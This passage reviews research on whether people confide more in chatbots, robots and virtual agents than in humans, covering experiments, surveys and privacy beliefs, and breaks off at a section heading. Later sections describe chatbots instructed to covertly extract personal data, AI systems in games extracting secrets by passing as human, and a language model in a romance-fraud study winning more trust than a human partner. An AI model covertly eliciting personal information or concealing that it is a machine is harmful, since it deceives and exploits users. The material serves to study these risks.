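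Participants disclosed just as much whether they thought they were talking to a chatbot or a person. They also benefited more from talking about their feelings than about their schedule, and this difference was the same for both supposed partners. Calling the partner a machine therefore had no effect on disclosure here, although it reduced fear in the Ellie experiment in Los Angeles. However, the "human" label in that experiment meant that a stranger was watching and controlling the virtual interviewer, while here it meant an ordinary conversation partner.

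In Ho's later work, *Understanding the impact of conversational AI on supportive interactions* (2018), participants again believed they were talking to either a chatbot or a person, and their partners gave either validating or invalidating replies. Only the type of reply affected participants' immediate reactions, but their disclosure and later well-being depended on whether they thought the partner was a chatbot or a person. So even in the same researcher's experiments, people did not always disclose equally to both.

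In *Digital Confessions* (2024), 286 participants talked to a human or a chatbot that was either high or low in empathy. They rated their disclosures as equally intimate with both. They feared judgement less with the chatbot but trusted the human more. These two differences may have cancelled each other out, although only how anonymous people felt directly affected intimacy.

Finding no difference does not prove that the two are equal. If half the participants were in each condition, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of about 0.33. It could easily have missed 0.2, the advantage that Weisband and Kiesler found for computers over paper. But the result makes it unlikely that a chatbot has an advantage close to the 0.62 they found for computers over face-to-face interviews, at least for the kinds of things these participants talked about.

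### A person in the room

When researchers include a human listener in the room, participants often disclose more to that person than to the machines. Laban, George and colleagues (2020), in *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech*, ran three experiments in Glasgow with 26, 27 and 61 participants. Each participant spoke to a small humanoid robot, a Google voice assistant and a male experimenter, all of whom asked scripted questions. The experimenter stayed silent during the answers so that his role would be similar to the machines'. He also controlled both machines by pressing buttons, though participants believed that the machines worked by themselves.

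| Average words per disclosure | Human | Robot | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 132 | 97 | 90 |
| Experiment 2 | 89 | 46 | 47 |
| Experiment 3 | 127 | 86 | 85 |

The differences between the human and the machines were statistically significant in the second and third experiments. In the third, participants also felt they had disclosed more to the human than to either machine. The robot's body did not affect how long their answers were, since they said about as much to a speaker on a table.

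Length is a crude measure of disclosure. The questions were about everyday matters such as work, money, friends and health, so many participants may have had little to hide. Most had also never talked with a robot before. The results are good evidence that people say more to a human about ordinary subjects, but weak evidence about how they disclose secrets.

Yokotani, Takagi and Wakashima (2018) asked about more private matters in *Advantages of Virtual Agents over Clinical Psychologists during Comprehensive Mental Health Interviews*. Fifty-five Japanese students were each interviewed twice, once by a female virtual agent and once by a male clinical psychologist with more than ten years' experience. Half met the agent first. The students felt far more rapport with the psychologist and told him more about anxiety and past depression.

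Four students with signs of an eating disorder, however, disclosed more to the agent than to the psychologist. One woman told the agent that her periods had stopped, but did not tell the psychologist. Another told the agent that binge eating happened more than twice a week, but told the psychologist it had happened once in six months. A man gave his weight as under 51 kg to the agent and over 52 kg to the psychologist. The fourth reported binge eating only to the agent.

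There are only four of these cases, and the agent differed from the psychologist in sex as well as in being a machine. Yokotani and colleagues think the students may have found it hard to discuss their bodies with a man. If so, they might have told a female psychologist what they told the agent.

The psychologist's advantage on depression and anxiety has a similar problem. He used a longer and more detailed interview, so some of the extra symptoms may have come from better questions. His follow-up questions also corrected both underreporting and overreporting, which an interviewer that can't clarify answers may miss. Three students who had recently drunk until they blacked out told the agent too little about alcohol problems for a diagnosis, perhaps because they didn't regard blackouts as a problem. Five others met the agent's criteria for alcohol abuse but didn't meet the psychologist's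 after closer questioning.

Results also depend on which human the machine is compared with. Yokotani and colleagues cite earlier work in which people felt more rapport with an operator-controlled virtual human than with a semi-professional interviewer, who is easier to outperform than an experienced psychologist. Lucas and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Pickard and colleagues in which people felt more comfortable disclosing to an automated interviewer than to its human counterpart.

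Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) present the most direct recent challenge to the idea that people disclose more to machines, in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation with a doctor in person, a doctor through a computer, or a chatbot. The consultation ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 for the doctor in person, 4.23 for the doctor online and 3.85 for the chatbot. The difference between the doctor in person and the chatbot was *d* = 0.59. People also felt no less inhibited with the chatbot.

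The difference between the chatbot and the online doctor was not statistically significant, and the comparison is doubtful because many participants apparently took the online doctor for a machine. When participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they had chatted with a machine, the online doctor group averaged 5.12 and the chatbot group 5.92. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people would prefer to see a doctor in person than that they are wary of chatbots in particular.

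Participants in this experiment read a transcript and predicted what they would do, but none of them actually disclosed anything. Their predictions may be inaccurate, since someone who says she would never tell a chatbot about hearing voices might still do so at three in the morning when no doctor is available.

### Chatbots as assessors, and the arrival of language models

Whether candidates are candid with machines matters to employers. In *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, Dukanovic and Krpan (2025) compared personality scores that an AI chatbot inferred from conversation with scores from conventional tests, in a real hiring context. They used propensity score matching rather than random assignment, pairing people from the two groups who had similar chances of being in either, based on their recorded characteristics. This method cannot correct for differences that nobody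 recorded.

Dukanovic and Krpan found that the chatbot's scores were less affected by social desirability bias than a test's, but did not significantly predict real-world outcomes. They did not compare the chatbot with human interviewers. The lower bias doesn't necessarily mean that applicants were more honest with the chatbot, because they may have found it harder to work out which answers would raise their scores when a program was inferring traits from their conversation. A lot of random error in the scores would also produce both findings, because random error is unrelated both to applicants' desire to look good and to their later performance.

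Few of the machines in this research resemble a current chatbot. Ellie chose from a library of prepared responses, the Glasgow robot followed a script, the Japanese agent worked through a diagnostic questionnaire, and the medical chatbot of 2026 was a screenshot. Large language models, by contrast, can reply to what a person has just said. Ho, Hancock and Miner's experiment, which found that people disclosed as much to a "chatbot" as to a person, is therefore one of the more relevant ones today, because its "chatbot" replied as well as a human did.

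Newer work suggests that the task also affects disclosure, whatever people think of the machine. In *Alter egos alter engagement*, a 2025 experiment on AI chatbots and mental well-being, participants who took another perspective made longer and deeper disclosures without becoming more abstract. A small change in instructions may affect disclosure as much as replacing the listener, and any chatbot designer can make one.

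### When the advantage appears

The experiments look less contradictory when they are sorted by what each one compared and measured.

| Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual human, "automated" or "operated" (Gratch and colleagues) | Fear, impression management | Both lower when "automated" |
| The same experiment (Abrams) | Openness and sadness on video | Both higher when "automated" |
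| Human partner, labelled chatbot or human (Public Health Post) | Amount disclosed | No difference |
| Chatbot or human (*Digital Confessions*) | Self-rated intimacy | No difference |
| Robot, voice assistant or human (Laban and colleagues) | Number of words | More to the human in two of three experiments |
| Virtual agent or psychologist (Yokotani and colleagues) | Symptoms | More mood and anxiety symptoms to the psychologist; severer eating symptoms to the agent |
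| Imagined chatbot or doctor (Alsaad and colleagues) | Stated willingness | Higher for the doctor in person |
| Virtual human or anonymous form (Lucas and colleagues) | Symptoms | More to the virtual human, clearly so only in the smaller study |

Machines do much better on measures of fear and comfort than on measures of what people actually said. *Digital Confessions* found both patterns in the same participants, who were less afraid of the chatbot's judgement but no more intimate in what they told it. Reduced fear often does not lead to more disclosure, so it should not be cited as proof of it.

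The sensitivity of the topic explains some of the remaining variation. In surveys, the computer's advantage was larger for more sensitive behaviour. The Glasgow and Japanese results fit that pattern, since people talked more to a human about daily life and a few were franker with a machine about their weight and eating. Alsaad and colleagues' result doesn't fit, because hearing voices is a highly stigmatized symptom. One difference is that a patient who hears voices wants help and may think only a doctor can give it, while the students with eating disorders had come for an experiment rather than treatment.

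People are therefore most likely to disclose more to a machine than to a human listener when they are ashamed of a particular fact, worry about what that listener will think of it, and don't need the listener's help. A sensitive topic alone is not enough. This conclusion is tentative because no single experiment varied all of these conditions, and the best evidence about shame comes from four students.

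The experiments also didn't test whether people disclose more to a machine than to relatives, the comparison that matters most for someone like the woman with the credit card debts. The human listeners were strangers, researchers and professionals, whereas her relatives would remember what she said and be affected by it. Even if people disclose no more to a chatbot than to a friendly stranger, they could still tell it a great deal that they will never tell their families.

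## Why a machine can be easier to confide in

The woman with the credit card debts may not tell her sister because she dreads her sister's opinion of her, expects the news to reach the rest of the family, or doesn't want to give her sister something else to worry about. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) describes such choices using social exchange theory, in which people weigh the benefits they hope to get from telling, such as relief or advice, against risks such as embarrassment. Confiding in a machine might reduce any of these risks. It might also increase the benefits if people respond to the machine as they would to a sympathetic listener. Most results so far fit more than one of these explanations, but the explanations lead to different predictions about what happens as machines become more like people.

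### Less fear of being judged

People may censor themselves less with a machine because it seems unable to form an opinion of them, so social desirability bias would be lower. Alsaad and colleagues distinguish this apparent inability to judge from anonymity. A patient could give a chatbot her full name and still think it can't judge her morally. If this explanation is right, the extra disclosure should be largest for shameful facts and for people who worry a lot about what others think, and it should shrink when a machine seems more like somebody watching.

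The experiment with Ellie supports part of this, since people were less afraid when they thought the interviewer was automated. *Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?* tested the effect of adding a face. It compared four conditions that used the same interviewer's voice: the interviewer in person, the voice alone on a computer, the voice with an animated face that moved little, and the voice with one that moved more. On most of the ten questions in the main analysis, the 235 respondents disclosed more to the voice alone than in any other condition, even though no person was behind the animated faces either. The researchers chose those questions because answers to the voice and to the interviewer differed on them, generally with more disclosure to the voice. That choice probably exaggerates the voice's lead over the faces as well.

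*Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025) cites a finding by Pickard and Roster that people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to an animated agent or a human interviewer. The review *From robots to chatbots* describes a study in which people disclosed less to a counselling chatbot when it had a visual interface cue.

In Alsaad and colleagues' study of an imagined mental health consultation, people felt no less inhibited with a chatbot than with a doctor, which is evidence against this explanation. But people who felt uninhibited were far more willing to disclose to either one (the correlation was 0.88). Both measures came from one questionnaire about one scenario, which inflates a correlation. Even so, the results suggest that feeling unjudged may matter a good deal, and that a chatbot does not reliably make people feel that way.

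### Who gains most: social anxiety

If fear of judgement keeps people quiet, socially anxious people should benefit most from talking to a machine. Kang and Gratch (2010), in *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure*, tested this with 108 adults in Los Angeles. Each participant imagined meeting a possible flatmate and answered ten questions, including what they felt most guilty about and what their most common sexual fantasy was. Their conversation partner appeared as ordinary video, as video filtered down to outlines, or as an animated virtual human that nodded and shifted posture in response to the speaker.

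With the virtual human, more socially anxious people disclosed more. People one standard deviation higher in social anxiety scored 0.48 standard deviations higher in disclosure, after adjusting for self-consciousness. The association was not significant in either video condition. However, each condition had only 36 people, so the association could be significant in one condition and not in another even if the conditions don't really differ.

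The larger problem is that Kang and Gratch told participants that another participant was controlling the virtual human. The anxious people thought they were opening up to a person, who would see them in the same animated form. The experiment may therefore show the benefit of hiding one's face more than the benefit of having no human judge.

*Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* cites a study in which socially anxious people felt less anxious and showed less tension with a robot than with a human. This finding shows that they felt more at ease, not that they disclosed more. According to *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, very socially anxious students often prefer technological media to talking face to face. Social anxiety may therefore affect who confides in a chatbot, even if it has little effect on what they say.

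### Anonymity and the appearance of privacy

People sometimes confide in a stranger on a train, even though the stranger can judge them. They may not mind being judged because the stranger doesn't know their name and they will never meet again. People could confide in a chatbot for the same reason if they think their words won't be kept or passed on. If so, they should disclose less to a chatbot that remembers and more to one that promises to forget, whether or not the promise is true. *Digital Confessions* found that perceived anonymity directly affected the intimacy of disclosures, which fits this explanation.

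*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) tested the effect of memory more directly by randomly assigning 127 Americans to one of two chatbots. One introduced itself as a friendly stranger that would not remember the conversation, and the other as a companion that would. The companion also displayed the previous day's chat above the new one. Everyone had two short conversations about a day apart, one on loneliness and lost relationships and the other on hobbies. Both chatbots asked the same questions, and a language model wrote brief acknowledgements of the answers.

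When the questions about loneliness came first, people rated their comfort with the stranger at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.2 for the companion. When the questions about hobbies came first, the difference in comfort disappeared, and people were more eager to keep talking to the companion. They rated themselves about equally honest with both. Their answers averaged 84 words to the stranger and 71 to the companion, a difference that could be due to chance.

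The experiment can't separate the effect of privacy from that of not being judged, because the stranger also said in its greeting that forgetting would help it "remain judgement free". It does show that people's comfort depends little on what actually happens to their data. The researchers logged every message for debugging and word counts, including those sent to the chatbot that supposedly forgot, but did not read them.

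People may also disclose more to machines because they believe machines are more secure and trustworthy than people, a belief called the "machine heuristic". Cox cites work by Sundar and Kim in which people who held this belief more strongly were more likely to give personal information to a conversational system. But mistaken beliefs about privacy are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the computer scientists in Weisband and Kiesler's account knew the risks and still disclosed more than other people did.

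### Social habits and returned confidences

The explanations so far depend on a machine lacking something that a human listener has. Another is that people treat computers as they treat each other. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, review experiments in which people "mindlessly" applied social rules to computers, including gender stereotypes. Cues such as speech or turn-taking trigger habits learned from dealing with people, even in users who don't believe the computer is a person. One such habit is reciprocity, the feeling that we should confide in someone who has confided in us. If this explanation is right, people should disclose more to a machine that gives personal-sounding information, and more to one with more human-like cues.

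*Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000), a consumer research study, tested whether people reciprocate when a computer discloses information about itself. In the first experiment, a computer with no face or voice interviewed people by text, moving from casual to very intimate questions. Some versions introduced questions with information about the computer, while comparison versions used introductions of similar length that described the coming question. People were more likely to reveal intimate information when the computer had first revealed something about itself, and they found that computer more attractive. The order of the questions mattered too, because an intimate question seems more appropriate after milder ones.

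Her second experiment found that such an exchange can affect how consumers behave in later interactions, which suggests that getting people to confide could change their behaviour as well as supply data.

The reciprocity result may have a simpler explanation. A computer that talks about itself gives an example of a frank answer, and people may copy it without feeling any obligation. Moon's question-order effect doesn't require social habits either, since a paper form can also start with easy questions.

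Kang and Gratch (2014), in *Exploring users' social responses to computer counseling interviewers' behavior*, extended Moon's design to spoken interviews with 171 adults. The interviewer was an animated character that nodded, one that never nodded, or only a voice. It disclosed something about itself before all ten questions, before only the first three, or not at all. These disclosures were about being a program. For instance, before asking what people felt guilty about, it said that it sometimes crashed at the worst possible moment.

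Coders scored how much people disclosed at three levels of intimacy. At the middle level, the average was 33.2 when the interviewer always disclosed, 29.1 when it never did, and 23.5 when it stopped disclosing after three questions. If reciprocity alone explained these results, the last group would have scored between the other two. Kang and Gratch suggest that the sudden stop felt unnatural.

The high score also depends heavily on one group of 19 people, who averaged 49.3 when speaking to a nodding character that always disclosed information about itself. The published averages imply a mean of about 26 for the other eight groups. With the voice alone, people instead scored higher when it said nothing about itself (32.6) than when it always disclosed (about 23, by the same calculation).

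In this experiment, the interviewer's disclosures led participants to say more at the middle level of intimacy, where a typical statement was "I like to go shopping". The disclosures made no significant difference at the most intimate level, which included admissions such as cheating on a girlfriend.

Schouten's *An Experimental Test of Processes Underlying Self-Disclosure in Computer-Mediated Communication* found that pairs of people disclosed more through a computer than face to face, whether or not they could see each other. The only explanation the results supported was that they asked each other more direct questions. A chatbot that keeps asking questions might likewise learn a lot without any special appeal as a listener.

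### Language models that talk about themselves

A language model can make up a personal story to share with each user that matches the user's own worry. Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, used GPT-4o to ask people about a career worry and then generate five fictional characters who had faced something similar. Each user chose one to talk to. A user worried about getting into AI research might be offered a 26-year-old graduate who had struggled to find a research post. Other participants talked to a chatbot with no persona, or to one that made generic remarks such as "I've felt that too".

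The tailored persona produced the most rapport among the 170 people in the analysis. Choosing a character may itself have added to the rapport, and Oh and colleagues measured how people felt about the conversation rather than how much they disclosed.

Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, varied how deeply a scripted AI counsellor talked about its own experience and emotions, and whether it looked machine-like or human-like. Among 193 students, intimacy with the machine-like counsellor was highest when it disclosed a little and fell when it described deep emotions. With the human-like counsellor, ratings generally rose with the depth of disclosure. A machine's talking about itself seems to work better when it also looks human, which is consistent with Kang and Gratch's voice-only result. Jang and colleagues measured how students rated the counsellor, not what they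 revealed to it.

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), AI-written replies contained more self-disclosure than human-written ones. People felt closer to partners who disclosed more, though disclosure accounted for only about 6% of the variation in closeness. The AI's overall advantage in closeness appeared only when the researchers labelled it as human. A chatbot that says it is a machine may therefore gain less from telling stories about itself.

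There is some direct evidence that chatbots can get people to confide in them by disclosing things about themselves. Oh and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which a chatbot's self-disclosure increased users' own. But Jang and colleagues cite a case in which a chatbot's deep disclosures failed to create intimacy and unsettled some users.

### Always available, and never burdened

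Confiding in a friend takes up the friend's time and may leave her worried. It can also oblige the person confiding to offer sympathy in return, and friends aren't always available. A chatbot avoids these drawbacks, so people are likely to confide more often, especially about problems they have already discussed too many times with everyone they know. The difference is likely to be greatest at night and among people with few friends.

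Laboratory experiments are badly suited to testing whether people confide in machines because they are available, since every participant gets a listener with time to spare. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* describes an experiment in which people talked to a robot ten times over five weeks and disclosed more as the weeks went on. But people also open up to human acquaintances over time. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* lists avoiding face-to-face contact, managing embarrassment and keeping control among the motives for seeking mental health support from AI. Those motives fit fear of judgement better than convenience. Availability may still explain a large part of what people tell chatbots, but it has the weakest evidence of the four explanations.

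### What a warm chatbot with memory should do

People should disclose less to a more human-like system if they confide in machines because machines don't judge, but more if they confide out of social habit. The survey experiment with animated faces supports the first prediction, and Kang and Gratch's 2014 experiment partly supports the second. In the latter, middle-level disclosure averaged 33.8 with a character that nodded, 24.9 with one that never nodded and 27.2 with a voice alone. Nodding shows interest, and without it a face may seem like just an observer.

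The experiments also measured different things. The survey experiment asked people sensitive questions, whereas the interviews measured how much people said about themselves. Fear of judgement may determine whether people admit a shameful fact, while social response may determine how much they say about everything else. This would fit what the Japanese students did when they told a machine about binge eating but talked more to a psychologist about their moods. It is a guess until an experiment measures both outcomes while varying how human the machine seems.

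If the guess is right, a typed chatbot should be easy to confide in, because it has no face but still responds to everything the user says. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a theory that people feel close to a listener whose response makes them feel understood, validated and cared for. Language models can write any number of such replies.

But fluent replies could make a chatbot seem more capable of judging the user. Cox and colleagues found that people who believed more strongly that chatbots can be intelligent felt closer to the chatbot they used and enjoyed the conversation more, but wrote less. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of this belief was associated with about seven fewer words, in answers that averaged under 80. These people may have been more guarded, or may have thought an intelligent listener needed less explanation.

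A chatbot's memory should make a first confession harder and later ones easier. New users have reason to be wary of a chatbot that will remember what they say, but in Cox and colleagues' experiment, participants' discomfort disappeared when an easy conversation came first. People who want to keep talking may eventually disclose more in total, even if they are more careful each time. The experiment couldn't test this because it included only two short conversations.

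Researchers have also yet to establish whether a machine's real memory, rather than a description of it, stops people from admitting things that records could confirm. They still need to test whether warmth increases such admissions or only makes conversations longer, and whether a language model's invented past leads users to disclose more about their own.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence |
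|---|---|---|
| Less fear of judgement | More shameful admissions to less human-like machines | More disclosure to a voice than to animated faces; no loss of inhibition in Alsaad and colleagues' scenario |
| Anonymity or apparent privacy | Less disclosure to a chatbot that remembers | Cox and colleagues found less comfort at first, but no clear change in honesty or length |
| Social habits | More disclosure to machines that react and confide | Moon supports reciprocity; Kang and Gratch found it only for moderately intimate talk |
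| Availability without burden | More frequent disclosure, especially at night and by isolated people | Largely untested |

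## What people tell chatbots, and what chatbots can draw out

In the experiments so far, a researcher supplied the listener, the questions and the time to talk. Chatbot users decide when to start a conversation and what to talk about, so evidence from ordinary use can show what people disclose without being asked.

### Payslips and pasted emails

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) describes two analyses of real chat logs. In one, Zhang and colleagues (a different team) found that users in a collection of ChatGPT conversations often revealed sensitive material such as medical records and payslips. The other found that users in a collection called WildChat frequently went beyond names and addresses to discuss their health, relationships and personal preferences.

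Both collections are public, and the people most careful with their secrets are unlikely to let their conversations end up in one. Some details may also be false, as Zhan and colleagues point out, and an analyst with only the text can't easily tell. The logs are therefore better evidence of the range of things people share than of how often they share them.

Someone who pastes a payslip into a chatbot probably wants help with a tax code, but she also discloses her salary and employer. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) observed ten computer science students using a simulated version of ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails and searching long documents. The documents also contained details such as names, addresses and social security numbers, and the instructions subtly encouraged the students to treat the data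 as real or as their own. The researchers did not mention privacy beforehand. In the ordinary version of the interface, the students concentrated on the task and showed limited concern for privacy.

Ten students handling invented data may have been more careless with it than with their own bank statements. But they were studying computer science, so they should have been better able than most users to see the risk. They gave the chatbot the information because it was in the text they wanted help with, and removing it would have taken effort. Shame and fear of judgement had little to do with their behaviour.

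### Secrets kept from other people

Many people also use chatbots for company or comfort. *A Third of UK Citizens Have Used AI for Emotional Support* (The Guardian, 2025) reports on research that the UK's AI Security Institute published in December 2025. People most commonly used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Amazon's Alexa. The figure includes social interaction as well as emotional support, so some of these people may have disclosed very little. It could include someone who chats to a smart speaker about football, for example.

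DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) reports a survey of nearly 2,000 American adults. Among those who used AI, 32% said they had told a chatbot something they had withheld from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. Among self-described AI enthusiasts, the figure was 56%. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and runs its own AI chat service, so it benefits if people worry about their privacy with other chatbots.

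The company's article also describes these secrets as things people had never shared with another person, which is a much stronger claim. A man who has told his therapist about his drinking but kept it from his mother could count towards the 32%.

The wording may also partly explain why 43% of AI users with children at home had told a chatbot something they had kept from others, compared with 25% of users without. For parents, DuckDuckGo lists "child" among the people they might have kept it from. Most parents keep a good deal from their children. For example, a mother who asks a chatbot how to explain a divorce to her children has usually not discussed it with them yet. Parents may also use chatbots more, or be younger, than users without children at home.

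Even if the 32% is accurate, it doesn't show that people disclose more to chatbots than to humans, because people may hide something from their families and still tell a person who offers help. To measure the difference, we would need to know what the same people would have told a discreet human who was free then.

Suppose that 32 of every 100 users have told a chatbot a secret. If 28 of those 32 would have told a debt adviser or a nurse just as readily, the chatbot's advantage is 4 people in 100. If only 10 would have, the advantage is 22 in 100. The survey is consistent with both cases. The experiments with human listeners make the smaller figure more plausible for people who could easily reach a suitable listener, but many people can't, especially at night.

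The 32% matters for influence whatever the size of the advantage. If a woman's sister knows about her debts, the sister may notice that a loan offer exploits them and tell her. If only the chatbot's owner knows, nobody close to her can warn her.

### What users believe happens to their words

Weisband and Kiesler suspected in 1996 that people disclosed more to computers because of a false sense of privacy. Many chatbot users seem to misunderstand what happens to their conversations. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 53% of respondents didn't know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on users' conversations by default. Only 25% realized that law enforcement can subpoena the chats, and 43% knew none of the six facts in the survey about how companies store, review and disclose conversations.

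However, ignorance is probably not the main reason people confide. About a third of self-described active AI users were unaware of the six facts, a somewhat smaller share than among the public as a whole. Yet the enthusiasts, who presumably overlap with these active users, were the most likely to have told a chatbot a secret.

The survey also found that 58% of people were uncomfortable with companies using their conversations for training. It did not test whether learning about the practice made anyone disclose less. Discomfort may have little effect on disclosure if holding back means losing a useful answer. Nezhad and colleagues describe earlier interviews in which ChatGPT users weighed the risks against the benefits. Some accepted the risk, while others removed sensitive details by hand or avoided the task.

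### A chatbot with instructions to ask

In these logs and surveys, users mostly chose what to tell the chatbots. Zhan and colleagues tested what happens when someone designs a chatbot to collect personal information. They recruited 600 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and kept 502 after excluding those who failed attention checks, hardly used the chatbot or gave the same answer throughout the questionnaire.

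Each person talked to one of 12 chatbots, which the researchers assigned at random. The 12 combined three language models with four sets of written instructions:

- The benign chatbot had ordinary instructions to converse with the user.
- The direct chatbot asked openly for personal information.
- The user-benefit chatbot answered the user's request first and then asked.
- The reciprocal chatbot also asked, but responded with sympathy, reassurance and short stories about other people's experiences.

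The paper calls the last three "malicious" because they were meant to gather data without participants knowing. Participants could talk about anything they liked. They learned the real purpose only at the end, when they could withdraw their data.

Software then searched the conversations for 103 categories of personal information and counted the details it found. One of the researchers checked 60 conversations by hand and agreed closely with the software. The count was therefore a reasonable measure of how much people disclosed, but an invented name counted as much as a real diagnosis.

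| Chatbot | Personal details obtained | Perceived privacy risk | Confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Close to zero | Lower | 3 |
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefit | Higher | 16 |
| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | Higher | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Fewer than direct, more than benign | Lower | 4 |

More than 90% of the people who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed something. The most common details were age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. People also disclosed health conditions and income, but less often. People might tell a stranger most of this, so the trial is better evidence about how chatbots can collect basic personal facts than about how they can get people to admit what they are ashamed of. The trial can't show whether people held back the sensitive details or the chatbots seldom asked for them.

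The direct and user-benefit chatbots both obtained significantly more details than the reciprocal one. The reciprocal chatbot still obtained a good deal of information, and people trusted it as much as they trusted the benign one. The paper's abstract describes strategies based on the social side of privacy as the most effective, but they were not the most effective by the number of details alone.

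### Answers that were not true

Zhan and colleagues asked people afterwards whether they had lied, and compared some of the details they had given with Prolific's existing demographic records. They could check 61 people this way, and 57 had been honest about whether they had given false details. The check confirmed that 40 people had given false details, 33 of whom had talked to the direct or user-benefit chatbots.

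The benign chatbot's low figure means little, because it rarely asked for anything. The reciprocal chatbot asked about as often as the other two malicious ones, so its four confirmed cases are more informative. Its sympathy seems to have made people less inclined to lie, even though it did not make them disclose more. An advertiser or a fraudster might prefer ten true details to fifteen that might be false.

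People noticed when a question didn't fit the conversation. One participant wanted advice about changing jobs and expected questions about skills, but the user-benefit chatbot asked for a name and age. Another said of the direct chatbot, "I felt like I was being interrogated." People expressed discomfort in 33.6% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the user-benefit one. Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, although a few people disliked its stories, which seemed artificial coming from a machine.

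One person told the reciprocal chatbot that it didn't need the information because it was "just an AI". That reaction doesn't fit the idea that people confide in machines because machines don't judge. A user might put an acquaintance's questions about family down to curiosity, but when a program asks them, may well wonder what the answers will be used for.

### The baseline problem

A figure sometimes quoted for the trial is that malicious chatbots obtained up to 12.5 times as much personal information. If the comparison is with the benign chatbot, the ratio is fragile, because the benign chatbot obtained almost nothing. It also combines two quantities, the number of questions and people's willingness to answer each one:

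details obtained = personal questions asked × share of questions answered

One chatbot can obtain many times more personal details than another entirely because it asks more questions. As a hypothetical example, suppose a benign chatbot asks one personal question in every two conversations and people answer 80% of them, so it obtains 0.4 details per conversation. Another chatbot asks ten per conversation and people answer half, so it obtains 5 details, or 12.5 times as many, even though people were less willing to answer any given question. The formula leaves out details that people volunteer.

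Differences between the language models also suggest that people disclose more when asked. The largest, Llama 3 70B, obtained the most information and tended to ask several questions at once. The smaller Mistral model obtained the least, and it often stopped asking after two or three exchanges and just answered the user. People who talked to Llama were more likely to think it asked for too much, but they trusted it no less. All three models are old as of late 2026, and current ones hold much better conversations, so repeating the trial now would probably draw out more information.

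In one comparison, Zhan and colleagues used a form that asked people for personal details before the conversation. Sharing was voluntary, and the form offered a more personalized chat in return. On the form, 24% of people disclosed anything, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to a malicious chatbot. While 6% answered every question on the form, more than 80% of the chatbot users responded to every request. People also gave the chatbots fuller and more personal accounts.

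This gap is far larger than the difference between computer and paper surveys, where people admitted things about 1.2 times as often on a computer. But the computer and paper versions asked the same questions for the same purpose. In the chatbot trial, the form was optional, stated that it was collecting data, and appeared before people had received anything in return. It is easy to leave a box on a form empty, but a chatbot asks its question while the user is waiting for help, and ignoring it can feel rude or seem likely to produce a worse answer.

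The trial shows that chatbots instructed to draw out information can do so, but not whether being machines helped them, because it had no human interviewer for comparison. A person typing into the same window with the same instructions might have obtained as much, or more.

### Games in which players had a reason to keep quiet

Most participants in the trial had no particular reason to refuse, but people in a larger AI Security Institute project did. Gausen described the project in her December 2025 talk. About 16,000 people played social deduction games, in which players use conversation to work out what others are hiding. The human players had secret information and an incentive not to share it if their partner was an AI.

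An AI system therefore had to get the secret from a player who had reason to be suspicious. Gausen called the systems "superhuman" at extracting secret information, meaning that they were better at it than people, though they could still have failed with many players. Her talk gives no success rates, so their advantage over people might be narrow or very wide.

The game's incentive makes the result hard to cite as evidence that people disclose more to machines. A player who recognized the AI had good reason to say nothing, so players who gave up their secrets had probably taken their partner for a human, or had been unsure and guessed wrong. Being a machine was a handicap in this game, and the systems seem to have succeeded by hiding it and by talking well.

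A secret in a game also differs from a secret about one's life. Players risked losing the incentive, but not their marriages or jobs, and they had no reason to feel ashamed of the information. People might guard a real secret more carefully, or they might guard it less because, outside a game, nobody has told them to expect an AI to try to get it.

### Partners who passed as human

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reached a similar result by a different method. It studied romance baiting, a fraud in which a scammer builds a relationship before asking for anything. For seven days, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners, a human and a language model, who followed the same instructions. The participants did not know that either partner was an AI.

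The participants sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the language model and trusted it more than they trusted the human. They were also more likely to do what it asked, and 46% did. When the researchers revealed that one partner was a language model, 20 of the 22 identified it correctly, but until then they had felt only brief doubts.

The study included only 22 people and measured trust and compliance, not disclosure. But it separates the effect of a chatbot's behavior from the effect of knowing it is a machine, which most chatbot experiments combine. The participants believed that both partners were human, so they can't have relaxed because they thought no human was judging them. Their trust in the language model must have come from what it wrote, how quickly it answered, or how attentive it was.

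In the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute also warned that people who don't know whether they're talking to a person or an AI may share sensitive information more freely. The warning accompanied RealityTest, the Institute's benchmark for studying uncertainty about identity and how models respond to it. This is a concern, not a measured effect. It makes more sense if people open up to what seems like an attentive human and would be more careful if they knew it was an AI. If people confided more in something they knew to be a machine, uncertainty should make them more guarded.

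### Listening and asking

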